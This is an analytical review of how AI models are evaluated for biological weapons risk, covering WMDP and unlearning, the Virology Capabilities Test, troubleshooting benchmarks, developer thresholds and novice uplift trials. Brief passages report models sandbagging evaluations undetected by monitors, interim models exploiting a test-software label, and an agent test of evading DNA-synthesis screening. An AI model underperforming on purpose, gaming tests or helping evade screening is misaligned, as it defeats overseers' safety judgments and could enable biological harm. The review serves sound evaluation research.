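Each word's probability depends on the question and the words before it. Dividing by the length n keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This method doesn't work for questions that require comparing the choices, such as those with "all of the above", so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 of them and kept 1,076 questions.

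| Model | All 1,273 questions | 868 without shortcuts | 1,076 fill-in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

Removing the shortcut questions lowers every model's score by 8 to 10 points but doesn't change their ranking. Some of that drop is automatic, because language models tend to get the removed questions right. Shortcuts therefore seem to inflate estimates of how much these models know while having little effect on comparisons between them.

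The fill-in version has a larger effect. Gemma-3 leads O'Brien and colleagues' model by 8 points on the full set, but the lead disappears on the fill-in version. It isn't obvious which result better reflects what the models know, because multiple choice rewards a model for eliminating bad answers, while the fill-in version can penalise a model that knows the fact but would have worded it differently. A gap of a few points between two models may reflect the format as much as their knowledge of biology.

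### What a low score shows

A low WMDP score is more reassuring for an ordinary model than for one that has gone through unlearning. An ordinary model that scores low has usually learned little about the subject. After unlearning, the same score could mean that the knowledge is gone, that it is still there but hard to reach, or that the model has become worse at handling the subject in general.

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training a probe, a simple classifier, to read the right answers from the model's activations. The probe did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the unlearned models no longer held the answers in an easily readable form. But when they used RMU on another 7-billion-parameter model and then trained it further on hacking-related text, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. They concede that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge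 more than remove it. They designed it for companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning just before release. For a model that anyone can download and retrain, a low WMDP score after RMU is weak evidence of safety.

The shortcut results also make the unlearning scores look odd. Zephyr scored 31.2% after RMU, so a person who knew no biology and always chose the longest answer would have beaten it by about 15 points. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous biology were almost the same size as Zephyr and scored about 40% on the full set, so a model that had never learned the material would probably have done better than Zephyr did. RMU seems to have disrupted Zephyr's ability to answer this kind of question at all, which would also explain why its score on ordinary virology fell to chance.

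A model that really lacks hazardous knowledge may still be able to help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave their filtered models the relevant abstract with each question. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, describes the results as close to those of the unfiltered model in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*. WMDP measures what a model can recall, but a model with a search tool may not need to recall much. A developer who wants to use a low score in a rule-out argument should therefore also test the model with the sources an attacker could give it.

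### Scores in 2026

The best models now score so high on WMDP that low scores are mainly relevant to small models and unlearning research. xAI, which develops the Grok models, still publishes its results. The Grok scores below come from its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI. GPT-4's scores from the original paper serve as a baseline.

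| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tested for the 2024 paper | 82.2% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| Grok 4 | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% |
| Human baseline | 61% | 43% | not reported |

All the Grok models are far above the human baselines, though xAI warns that these baselines probably underestimate specialists working in their own area.

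WMDP no longer separates the three newest models in biology. Grok 4.6 scores 0.9 points below Grok 4.5 in biology, or about 11 of 1,273 questions, and 2 points below it in chemistry, or about 8 questions. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The ranking is also misleading, because Grok 4.6 scores lowest of the three in biology and chemistry but highest on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, with 67% compared to 54% for Grok 4.20.

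On the cybersecurity questions, Grok 4.6 leads Grok 4.5 by almost 7 points, or about 137 questions, which is too many to be chance. However, Grok 4.20 had already scored 91% before either came out. Grok 4.5's lower score may have more to do with safeguards than with knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* says the company ran that model's biology and chemistry questions with safeguards on. SpaceXAI repeats those biology and chemistry scores in the later card, which says its tests generally ran without production safeguards. If the cybersecurity questions for Grok 4.5 were also run with safeguards on, refusals could have lowered its score, and the 7-point gain would not show that Grok 4.6 has more cybersecurity knowledge.

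These scores come from a single developer, but Ho and Berg (2025) had already found WMDP largely saturated across developers in June 2025, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They also thought that many of its questions resembled a science quiz more than real work, possibly because it was designed for unlearning rather than for measuring practical laboratory knowledge.

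Item response theory, which Ellison and colleagues used in their study of biology benchmarks, helps explain why a test stops working at this point. The theory estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model. In one common version for four-choice questions, the chance that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

P = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

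Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 4. On a question of difficulty 0, they answer correctly 96% and 99% of the time, so it would take hundreds of such questions to tell them apart reliably. On a question of difficulty 3.5, they answer correctly 53% and 72% of the time. A test for frontier models needs many questions like the second. Grok 4.6 got only about 127 of the WMDP biology questions wrong, and if some of those have a mistaken or ambiguous answer key, fewer are left to measure further progress.

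Saturation also removes most of WMDP's value as a rule-out test for these models. SpaceXAI includes WMDP among the biology and chemistry tests it treats as safety-threshold evaluations. It reports that Grok 4.6 scores below its thresholds for dual-use knowledge, and takes this to indicate limited practical uplift for someone who already has training. Other tests in the group may support that conclusion, but a score of 90% on WMDP-Bio can't add much support, because by Li and colleagues' reasoning only a low score would have been reassuring.

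## Expert-level biology tests and simulated laboratory work

Once the best models could answer most quiz questions about hazardous biology, evaluators turned to questions that specialists often get wrong, most of which concern failed experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains this focus. The company suspects that laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. Newer tests have the model work as an agent that analyses data, writes software or runs a simulated experiment.

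### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions. Virologists who had PhDs or were doctoral candidates wrote and reviewed them. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

Four statements can be marked true or false in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and ten in 1,024 ways, so random guessing would score about 6% at best, compared with 25% on WMDP.

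The same rule also gives low scores to people who know a lot. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%, although they could use the internet and, as Ho and Berg point out, the questions were in their own sub-fields. If a question has six statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of full credit is q⁶. A score of 22.1% corresponds to q = 78%, so a typical expert may be right about most statements and still fail most questions. A score of 61% corresponds to q = 92%.

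In the 2025 paper that introduced the test, SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists, or about 34 of the 36. By April 2026, the comparison with people was no longer very useful, because SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on its question-and-answer tests.

In the newest results, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT, roughly three points (about ten questions) higher than GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly better than its predecessor on a test of knowledge about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio concludes that the model is not a distinct jump in biological ability.

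SecureBio has also written VCT-v2, which is harder to pass by using shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that version as well, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% and 57.7% on the two versions. This is reassuring after the trouble with shortcuts in WMDP, because VCT scores that depended on shortcuts should have fallen on the new version, unless its questions were easier in some other way.

VCT has become a common benchmark. Researchers have used it in trials of novices with AI help, and experts have made forecasts conditional on VCT results.

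### Finding the mistake in a protocol

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests more broadly whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as interpreting figures, working with DNA sequences and planning a cloning experiment. A successor, *LABBench2*, adds tasks such as searching databases, judging the quality of sources and reading patents. Evaluators can run it with an agent that has tools.

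ProtocolQA is the part of LAB-Bench that safety evaluators use most directly to test troubleshooting. The model reads a published laboratory protocol with serious errors added, along with the disappointing result, and has to work out what to change. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions to require a short written answer instead of a multiple-choice one.

Published protocols may appear in a model's training data, so OpenAI also built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not online. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. For each protocol, they wrote three questions in which a subtle or realistic mistake leads to a failed result. A fourth test, which OpenAI made with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions that only people who work in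 the field or have tried the procedure should be able to answer.

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test. For three of them, the threshold is the 80th-percentile expert's score. For the Gryphon test, it is the score obtained by giving the experts' most common answer to each question. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the threshold on VCT and TroubleshootingBench regardless of how its refusals are scored, and fell short on ProtocolQA. Whether it exceeded the threshold on the Gryphon test depends on how its refusals are scored.

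| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Gryphon tacit-knowledge test | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

If c is the share of questions a model answers correctly and r is the share it refuses, the three scores are c, c/(1 − r) and c + r. OpenAI publishes the first and third, from which the second can be calculated. On the Gryphon test, GPT-6 Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Judged by the first score alone, the model would appear to be well below the experts.

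OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper limit. SecureBio leaves them out, in effect assuming that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. That may be wrong, since a model is most likely to refuse the most hazardous questions. Testing a variant of the model that doesn't refuse avoids the problem.

The expert thresholds are also based on few people. Twelve scientists took TroubleshootingBench, so the 80th percentile is near the second- or third-best score. Testing a different twelve scientists could easily have moved the threshold by several points, though probably not enough to put GPT-6 Astra below it.

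The ProtocolQA result is surprising. Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench largely saturated in June 2025, yet a much stronger model scores below OpenAI's expert threshold when it has to write its own answers. Multiple choice probably made the original questions much easier. Some written answers may also propose a sensible fix other than the one the question writer had in mind.

OpenAI thinks both the Gryphon test and TroubleshootingBench may be near saturation and is considering retiring them. This is strange for TroubleshootingBench, where even the most generous score is 63%, unless experts would disagree about the answers to many of the remaining questions.

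### What Epoch thinks the tests miss

Ho and Berg argue that VCT is substantially more informative about real biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. VCT tests tacit knowledge that would matter for producing animal viruses, while LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general. They doubt that ProtocolQA's artificial errors resemble the mistakes people make in a laboratory. They also note that an attacker could look up the correct version of a public protocol, so it is unclear what ability the test measures.

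This ranking of the three seems right, but it doesn't settle how worrying a high VCT score is. Ho and Berg think beating experts on VCT lends some credibility to the claim that models could help amateurs, but they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions.

One review found that none of the tests it covered measure the tacit knowledge that people learn with their hands. A model can detect that a sample looks wrong and still be unable to give a novice steady technique. The tests also don't account for the need for a well-equipped virology laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting notice.

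Both gaps make a high score less alarming, but Ho and Berg don't think they eliminate the risk. Virologists who discuss the dangers of synthetic viruses treat practical laboratory skills as one obstacle among several. Many people already have access to suitable laboratories, and advice could be what they lack. Ho and Berg therefore supported Anthropic's decision in 2025 to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, even though they found the evidence of danger weak.

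Gary Ackerman and colleagues tried to cover more of the route to an attack with the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, which they described in December 2025. They divided the route into a hierarchy of technical and operational tasks and wrote questions for each. From more than 7,000 candidates, they kept 1,010 after removing duplicates and questions that would reveal little about uplift. In a pilot, they tested one frontier model and had people judge the risk in its answers. They concluded that the benchmark can quickly show where a model's main risks lie. It covers much more of the route than VCT does, but it assesses only written answers, even for operational tasks, and results from one model can't show whether the benchmark ranks models correctly.

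### Predicting results that nobody has published

Troubleshooting tests mostly measure whether a model could help novices with known threats, which is the concern of OpenAI's High level. The Critical level in biology covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without people. To assess that level, OpenAI wants to know whether a model can predict how biological designs will behave. Accurate predictions would save an expert many failed experiments.

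The GPT-6 Astra card describes four such proxies. In each, the model predicts measurements it hasn't seen, and three use previously unpublished data. Each involves harmless organisms or proteins, or a low-risk experiment. Where OpenAI reports results for both the ordinary model and a full-strength variant, the table gives the better one.

| What the model predicts | Measure | OpenAI's threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
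|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How single changes affect a well-studied human protein | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well non-replicating particles with proteins from bat viruses enter cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear next in viruses that infect bacteria | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

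The prediction error in the last row is a negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the mutations that occurred. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over mutations, the gap of 3.18 means GPT-6 Astra assigned a typical mutation about 1/24 (e^−3.18) of the probability needed to reach the threshold.

OpenAI uses these as rule-out tests. It argues, for instance, that predicting changes to the human protein is a more constrained problem than open-ended design, so a model that does poorly on it probably has limited ability at the harder task. The inference is reasonable, but an expert doesn't need good predictions if trying many variants is cheap, and might get predictions from specialised software. OpenAI admits that setting the thresholds is difficult, and for three of the four it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

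A low score could also be deliberate. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI saw no sign that this had happened in the biology tests, but the finding weakens any safety argument that depends on a model failing a test.

### The new tests for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, keeps the High and Critical tests and adds a group of "informational" assessments. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of several of them. These resemble a scientist's work more closely than VCT does, and OpenAI treats the first two as exploratory internal evaluations.

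**Bio-Probe** tests whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet made public. For each one, the model reads about the experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis.

Using unpublished results is an excellent way to prevent memorisation, but 21 results make a small sample. A model that guessed by tossing a coin would get at least 15 of 21 right about 4% of the time, so 15 is roughly the lowest score that would rule out luck. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would reach 15 only 55% of the time. The results are also unlikely to be fully independent, because several came from the same academics. Bio-Probe could reveal an extraordinary ability to predict experiments, but it would often miss a weaker ability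 that was still useful.

Asking for a probability is useful because a scientist choosing experiments needs to know when to trust a prediction. *SciPredict*, another test of predicting experimental outcomes, found that models were comparable to human experts in overall accuracy but much worse at judging their own reliability. The models were right only about 20% of the time when they reported very high confidence. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they judged unanswerable without an experiment to about 80% on those they judged answerable.

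**EUREKA-Bench** has the model invent and implement new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. The problems cover enzymes, molecular properties, protein stability, gene regulation, and interactions between bacteria and the viruses that infect them. OpenAI grades the accuracy of a method's predictions separately from its novelty. This matters because a method can have either quality without the other.

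OpenAI intends this test as a proxy for scientific creativity, which could lead to dangerous research that nobody has thought to test for. It is less closely related to its target task than any other test in this group. A model that invents a prediction method can run it, see the score within minutes and try again, whereas getting feedback on a new idea about a pathogen requires laboratory work.

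OpenAI also tested for dangerous capabilities more directly, by inviting two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a full-strength variant would produce sensitive ideas about existing or new threats. Working under strict security, they used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. Their verdict is more relevant than any score on EUREKA-Bench, but readers can't check it because OpenAI is withholding the specific findings as a possible hazard. Because the prompts were simple, the exercise also reveals little about what an expert attacker could get from the same model.

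The third new assessment is **a simulated laboratory workflow** from Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings, a project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate simulated instruments, handle samples and interpret the data. Nobody guided it during a run, so it also had to recover from its own mistakes.

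A set of separate questions can't test that last requirement, although an agent's chance of finishing a long project depends heavily on it.

The simulation assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility, which leaves out the infrastructure problem that Ho and Berg raised, and simulated samples can go wrong only in ways the programmers anticipated. The result is therefore more relevant to an organisation with automated equipment than to a novice with a lab bench. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would cause concern.

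Two other harmless tests from OpenAI include some of the messiness of real laboratory work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, including the failed experiments and ambiguous images that published figures leave out. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) tested GPT-5's suggestions in a real laboratory, where the model's changes made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. This is strong evidence that a model can improve a real procedure when people can measure the result quickly, but the test covered a single well-defined protocol rather than a whole project.

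### Agents that use biological design tools

Specialised biological tools are a concern as well as language models. These tools can predict or generate proteins and other designs, but people generally need expertise to use them. An agent that operates the tools on a person's behalf could remove the need for that expertise.

RAND studied the early stages of biological design with agents based on seven frontier models. It tested whether each agent could choose suitable tools for a task, then examined how the agents handled EVEscape, which predicts how viruses may evolve, and ESM3, which generates proteins. The case studies covered the skills an agent would need to operate such tools without human help. They stop well short of a finished biological design, so success would show that one barrier had weakened, and failure would stop being informative once agents improved at ordinary software work.

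That improvement has been quick. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that general coding agents now make the software behind biological tools more accessible than dedicated scientific agents did in mid-2025. SecureBio tests a related ability with ReproBAIT, in which an agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the papers that describe it. The full-strength variant of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The full-strength variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, so some of the tools it rebuilt worked better than the originals.

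SecureBio's other agent test, which measures whether an agent can get around the safety checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA, is much closer to a target task. The full-strength variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. An early version with only some safeguards switched off refused just 2.1% of these requests. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warned that this help could still transfer to dangerous sequences. A test that uses a harmless input carries the same risk if its method works equally well on a hazardous one. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

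### How OpenAI and Anthropic reach a verdict

OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level in biology, the same level as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose a little on the tests for the Critical level. He worries about models that recognise a test and deliberately underperform, and is not fully confident that the model falls short of Critical.

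Anthropic uses two similar levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2.

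The two companies' lower levels are nearly the same, but their upper levels differ. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by helping an expert create a new threat, while Anthropic's CB-2 describes a model that can stand in for the expert. A model will probably be able to help an expert before it can replace one, so it could reach OpenAI's upper level while remaining below Anthropic's. Similar verdicts from the two companies therefore don't show that their models are equally dangerous.

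The verdict also applies to a model whose safeguards vary by user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to one underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A capability score for Mythos shows what the shared model can do, while a refusal test on Fable shows how much of that the public can get.

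### What a reader needs to know about a score

STREAM is a standard for reporting evaluations so that outsiders can judge them. It was developed in consultation with experts from governments, universities, civil society and frontier AI companies, and its first version covers chemistry and biology benchmarks. Developers who follow it report how a test relates to a threat, how they built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's ability, how the model and people scored, and how the results led to a conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three model reports from spring 2025 to find where developers could make their results easier to understand.

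Ho and Berg give an example of an unclear threshold from the same period. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set a threshold for significant additional risk in a trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon. The threshold was five times the performance of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%, an impossible score if the scale ends at 100%. The report didn't give the range of possible scores, though publishing it would hardly have helped an attacker.

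Readers can likewise learn little from a VCT score unless they know the marking rule, the experts' average and how the developer counted refusals. They also need to know whether the developer tested the ordinary model or a full-strength variant, and whether the model had tools.

Even a well-described test can have a fault that only the developer can find. OpenAI used to give models five proteins designed to bind to a target, only one of which did, without telling them how many worked. Its researchers read the transcripts and found that some interim versions had inferred the number from a label in the test's software. A model with no knowledge of biology could then score about 20% by guessing, against a threshold of 30%. The released GPT-6 Astra scored 0%. OpenAI retired the test and published the reason, which is more useful to other evaluators than the score.

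## Trials of novices with and without AI help

A model that beats virologists at troubleshooting may still be of little use to a novice, who has to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and then do the work by hand. The most direct test is to put novices in a laboratory and give only some of them the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

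### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site recruited 153 adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

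Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and video sites, and read forums but not post in them. The AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Active Site blocked chatbots for the internet group. It also blocked email and messaging for everyone, so that nobody could ask an expert.

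The participants attended up to 39 sessions of four hours each and worked on five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth (cell culture)
- joining pieces of DNA into two specified rings (molecular cloning)
- making particles of a harmless virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA (virus production)
- measuring the amount of a particular RNA in a sample

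The core series of tasks was cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together model the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. For each task, participants received a goal but no protocol. They had to work out a method and pick the materials from an inventory that also listed things they didn't need. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

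Active Site deliberately kept the tasks unconnected. The human cells had tested negative for pathogens, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, the gene-therapy virus does not cause disease, and the RNA came from an unrelated gene. A participant who succeeded at every task would have practised the skills without making anything hazardous.

### What the two groups achieved

Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

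The AI group had a higher success rate on every one of the five tasks except cloning, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

The difference in cell culture was larger among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% vs. 62.5%, P = 0.025). Excluding dropouts can bias a comparison, because AI may have affected who stayed. That probably matters little here, since the exclusion removed similar numbers from each group, 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet group.

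Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. A larger share of the AI group reached every step except the final step of cloning. This is evidence that AI helped novices get further, but it is weaker than 22 independent comparisons would be. The comparisons overlap heavily because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones.

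Because so few people completed the core sequence, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. In simplified form, it is

log odds of success = ease of the task + ability of the participant + effect of AI on that task

where the last term applies only to the AI group. The model treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so evidence about one task helps to estimate the others. It estimates that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure. Still, it agrees with the individual tasks in pointing to a modest benefit.

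The upper figure of 2.62 applies to a single task. Gains could compound over a project with several steps, but the trial showed no sign of that. For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Almost nobody in either group finished, so the main result is much less informative than a trial of 153 people would normally produce. When Active Site chose the number of participants, it expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At those rates, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Outside forecasters had also expected many more people to finish.

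At the internet group's observed completion rate of 6.6%, an AI that doubled the odds of success would raise completion to about 12.3%. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it would probably have missed an AI that almost doubled the number of novices who finished. An AI that tripled the odds would raise completion to about 17.4%, and the trial had a 73% chance of detecting that effect.

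Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes the same point more simply, noting that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with AI greatly reducing people's chances of finishing or more than doubling them.

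Active Site's planning estimates were wrong mostly on particular tasks. It had assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, which was about right. For cloning, it had assumed success rates of 58.5% without AI and 85.5% with it, but only 12 of the 77 people with AI (16%) succeeded.

### What the organisers supplied and what they withheld

Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so the trial did not test whether participants could obtain supplies or set up a workplace. Participants also did the tasks separately, without having to carry the product of one step into the next, and the cloning was simpler than most real cloning. Hong and colleagues warn that the results do not show that participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project.

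These omissions make the completion rates look higher than they would be in a real project, but other features of the trial probably lowered them. The sessions totaled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and participants had to promise not to study at home. Someone who worked full time for a year would have about 13 times as many hours. An attacker might also ask an experienced friend, choose an easier method or care more about succeeding.

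Both groups worked under the same conditions, so the conditions distort the completion rates more obviously than the comparison between the groups. But they could affect the comparison too. A model might be very helpful for finding suppliers or planning a laboratory, and the trial would not have detected this because nobody had to do either.

The models were also close to the best available, but only at the time of the trial. GPT-5 came out during the trial, on August 7, and participants had access to it for about two weeks. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

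### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to put a supplied ring of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, and the other five could use only the internet.

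On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the work, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had completed it. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without.

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. If AI had no effect, the AI group would still have at least three of the four first-attempt successes 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any gap.

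The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which repeatedly told participants to press a red button on machines that had no such button. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but participants said that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim to describe how people use AI instead of testing for statistical significance. This is good advice for a study of ten people, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs some estimate of how large the uplift is, which detailed observations can't provide.

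They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, to leave room for any uplift to show. But a task can be so hard that few people complete it even with AI, as the Active Site trial shows. Ideally, most novices would fail the task on their own but could manage it with a dangerously helpful model, and researchers can't be sure which tasks meet this standard until they have run the trial. One partial solution, suggested in the pilot study, is to divide the work into segments and let everyone attempt each segment, even if they failed the one before.

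They base the size of a trial on the attacker's persistence. Someone with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would make about 100 attempts on average, so a success rate of 1% per attempt would matter. They therefore suggest at least 100 people in the AI group. At that success rate, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one success, so a trial meant to rule out such a rate would have to be several times larger.

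### Novices answering questions at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a third trial, which found a much larger effect. Novices solved biological problems at a computer, with no laboratory work. The problems came from eight tests, including VCT and LAB-Bench.

Ten people, most of them from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked through six tests of shorter questions over two months. They alternated between using AI and using only the internet, so each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on the longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

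Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so U, the ratio of the two accuracies, is closer to 3.5. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the desk and laboratory trials, also presents 4.16 as a difference in accuracy.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts with internet only |
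|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One coding task involving DNA | 16.7% | 77.8% | no score |
| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | no score |

Experts without AI had taken four of the tests, and novices with AI outscored them on three. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison would be more convincing if both groups had been given the same amount of time.

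The long virology problem was the only test on which AI gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that AI would otherwise have helped mainly by finding the relevant literature. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, some of the uplift on the other tests may also have come from better searching.

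On several tests, models alone scored higher than novices with AI help. In molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. The novices often knew too little to recognise the best answer or to ask for it. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. That result is less reliable because a few participants found the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

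Almost 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that safeguards barely hinder misuse, which goes too far because a biology test question gives a model less reason to refuse than an open request for help with a weapon. The small sample is a more general weakness, since the ten people who answered all the shorter questions may not be typical of novices, although they answered enough questions to make a chance result unlikely.

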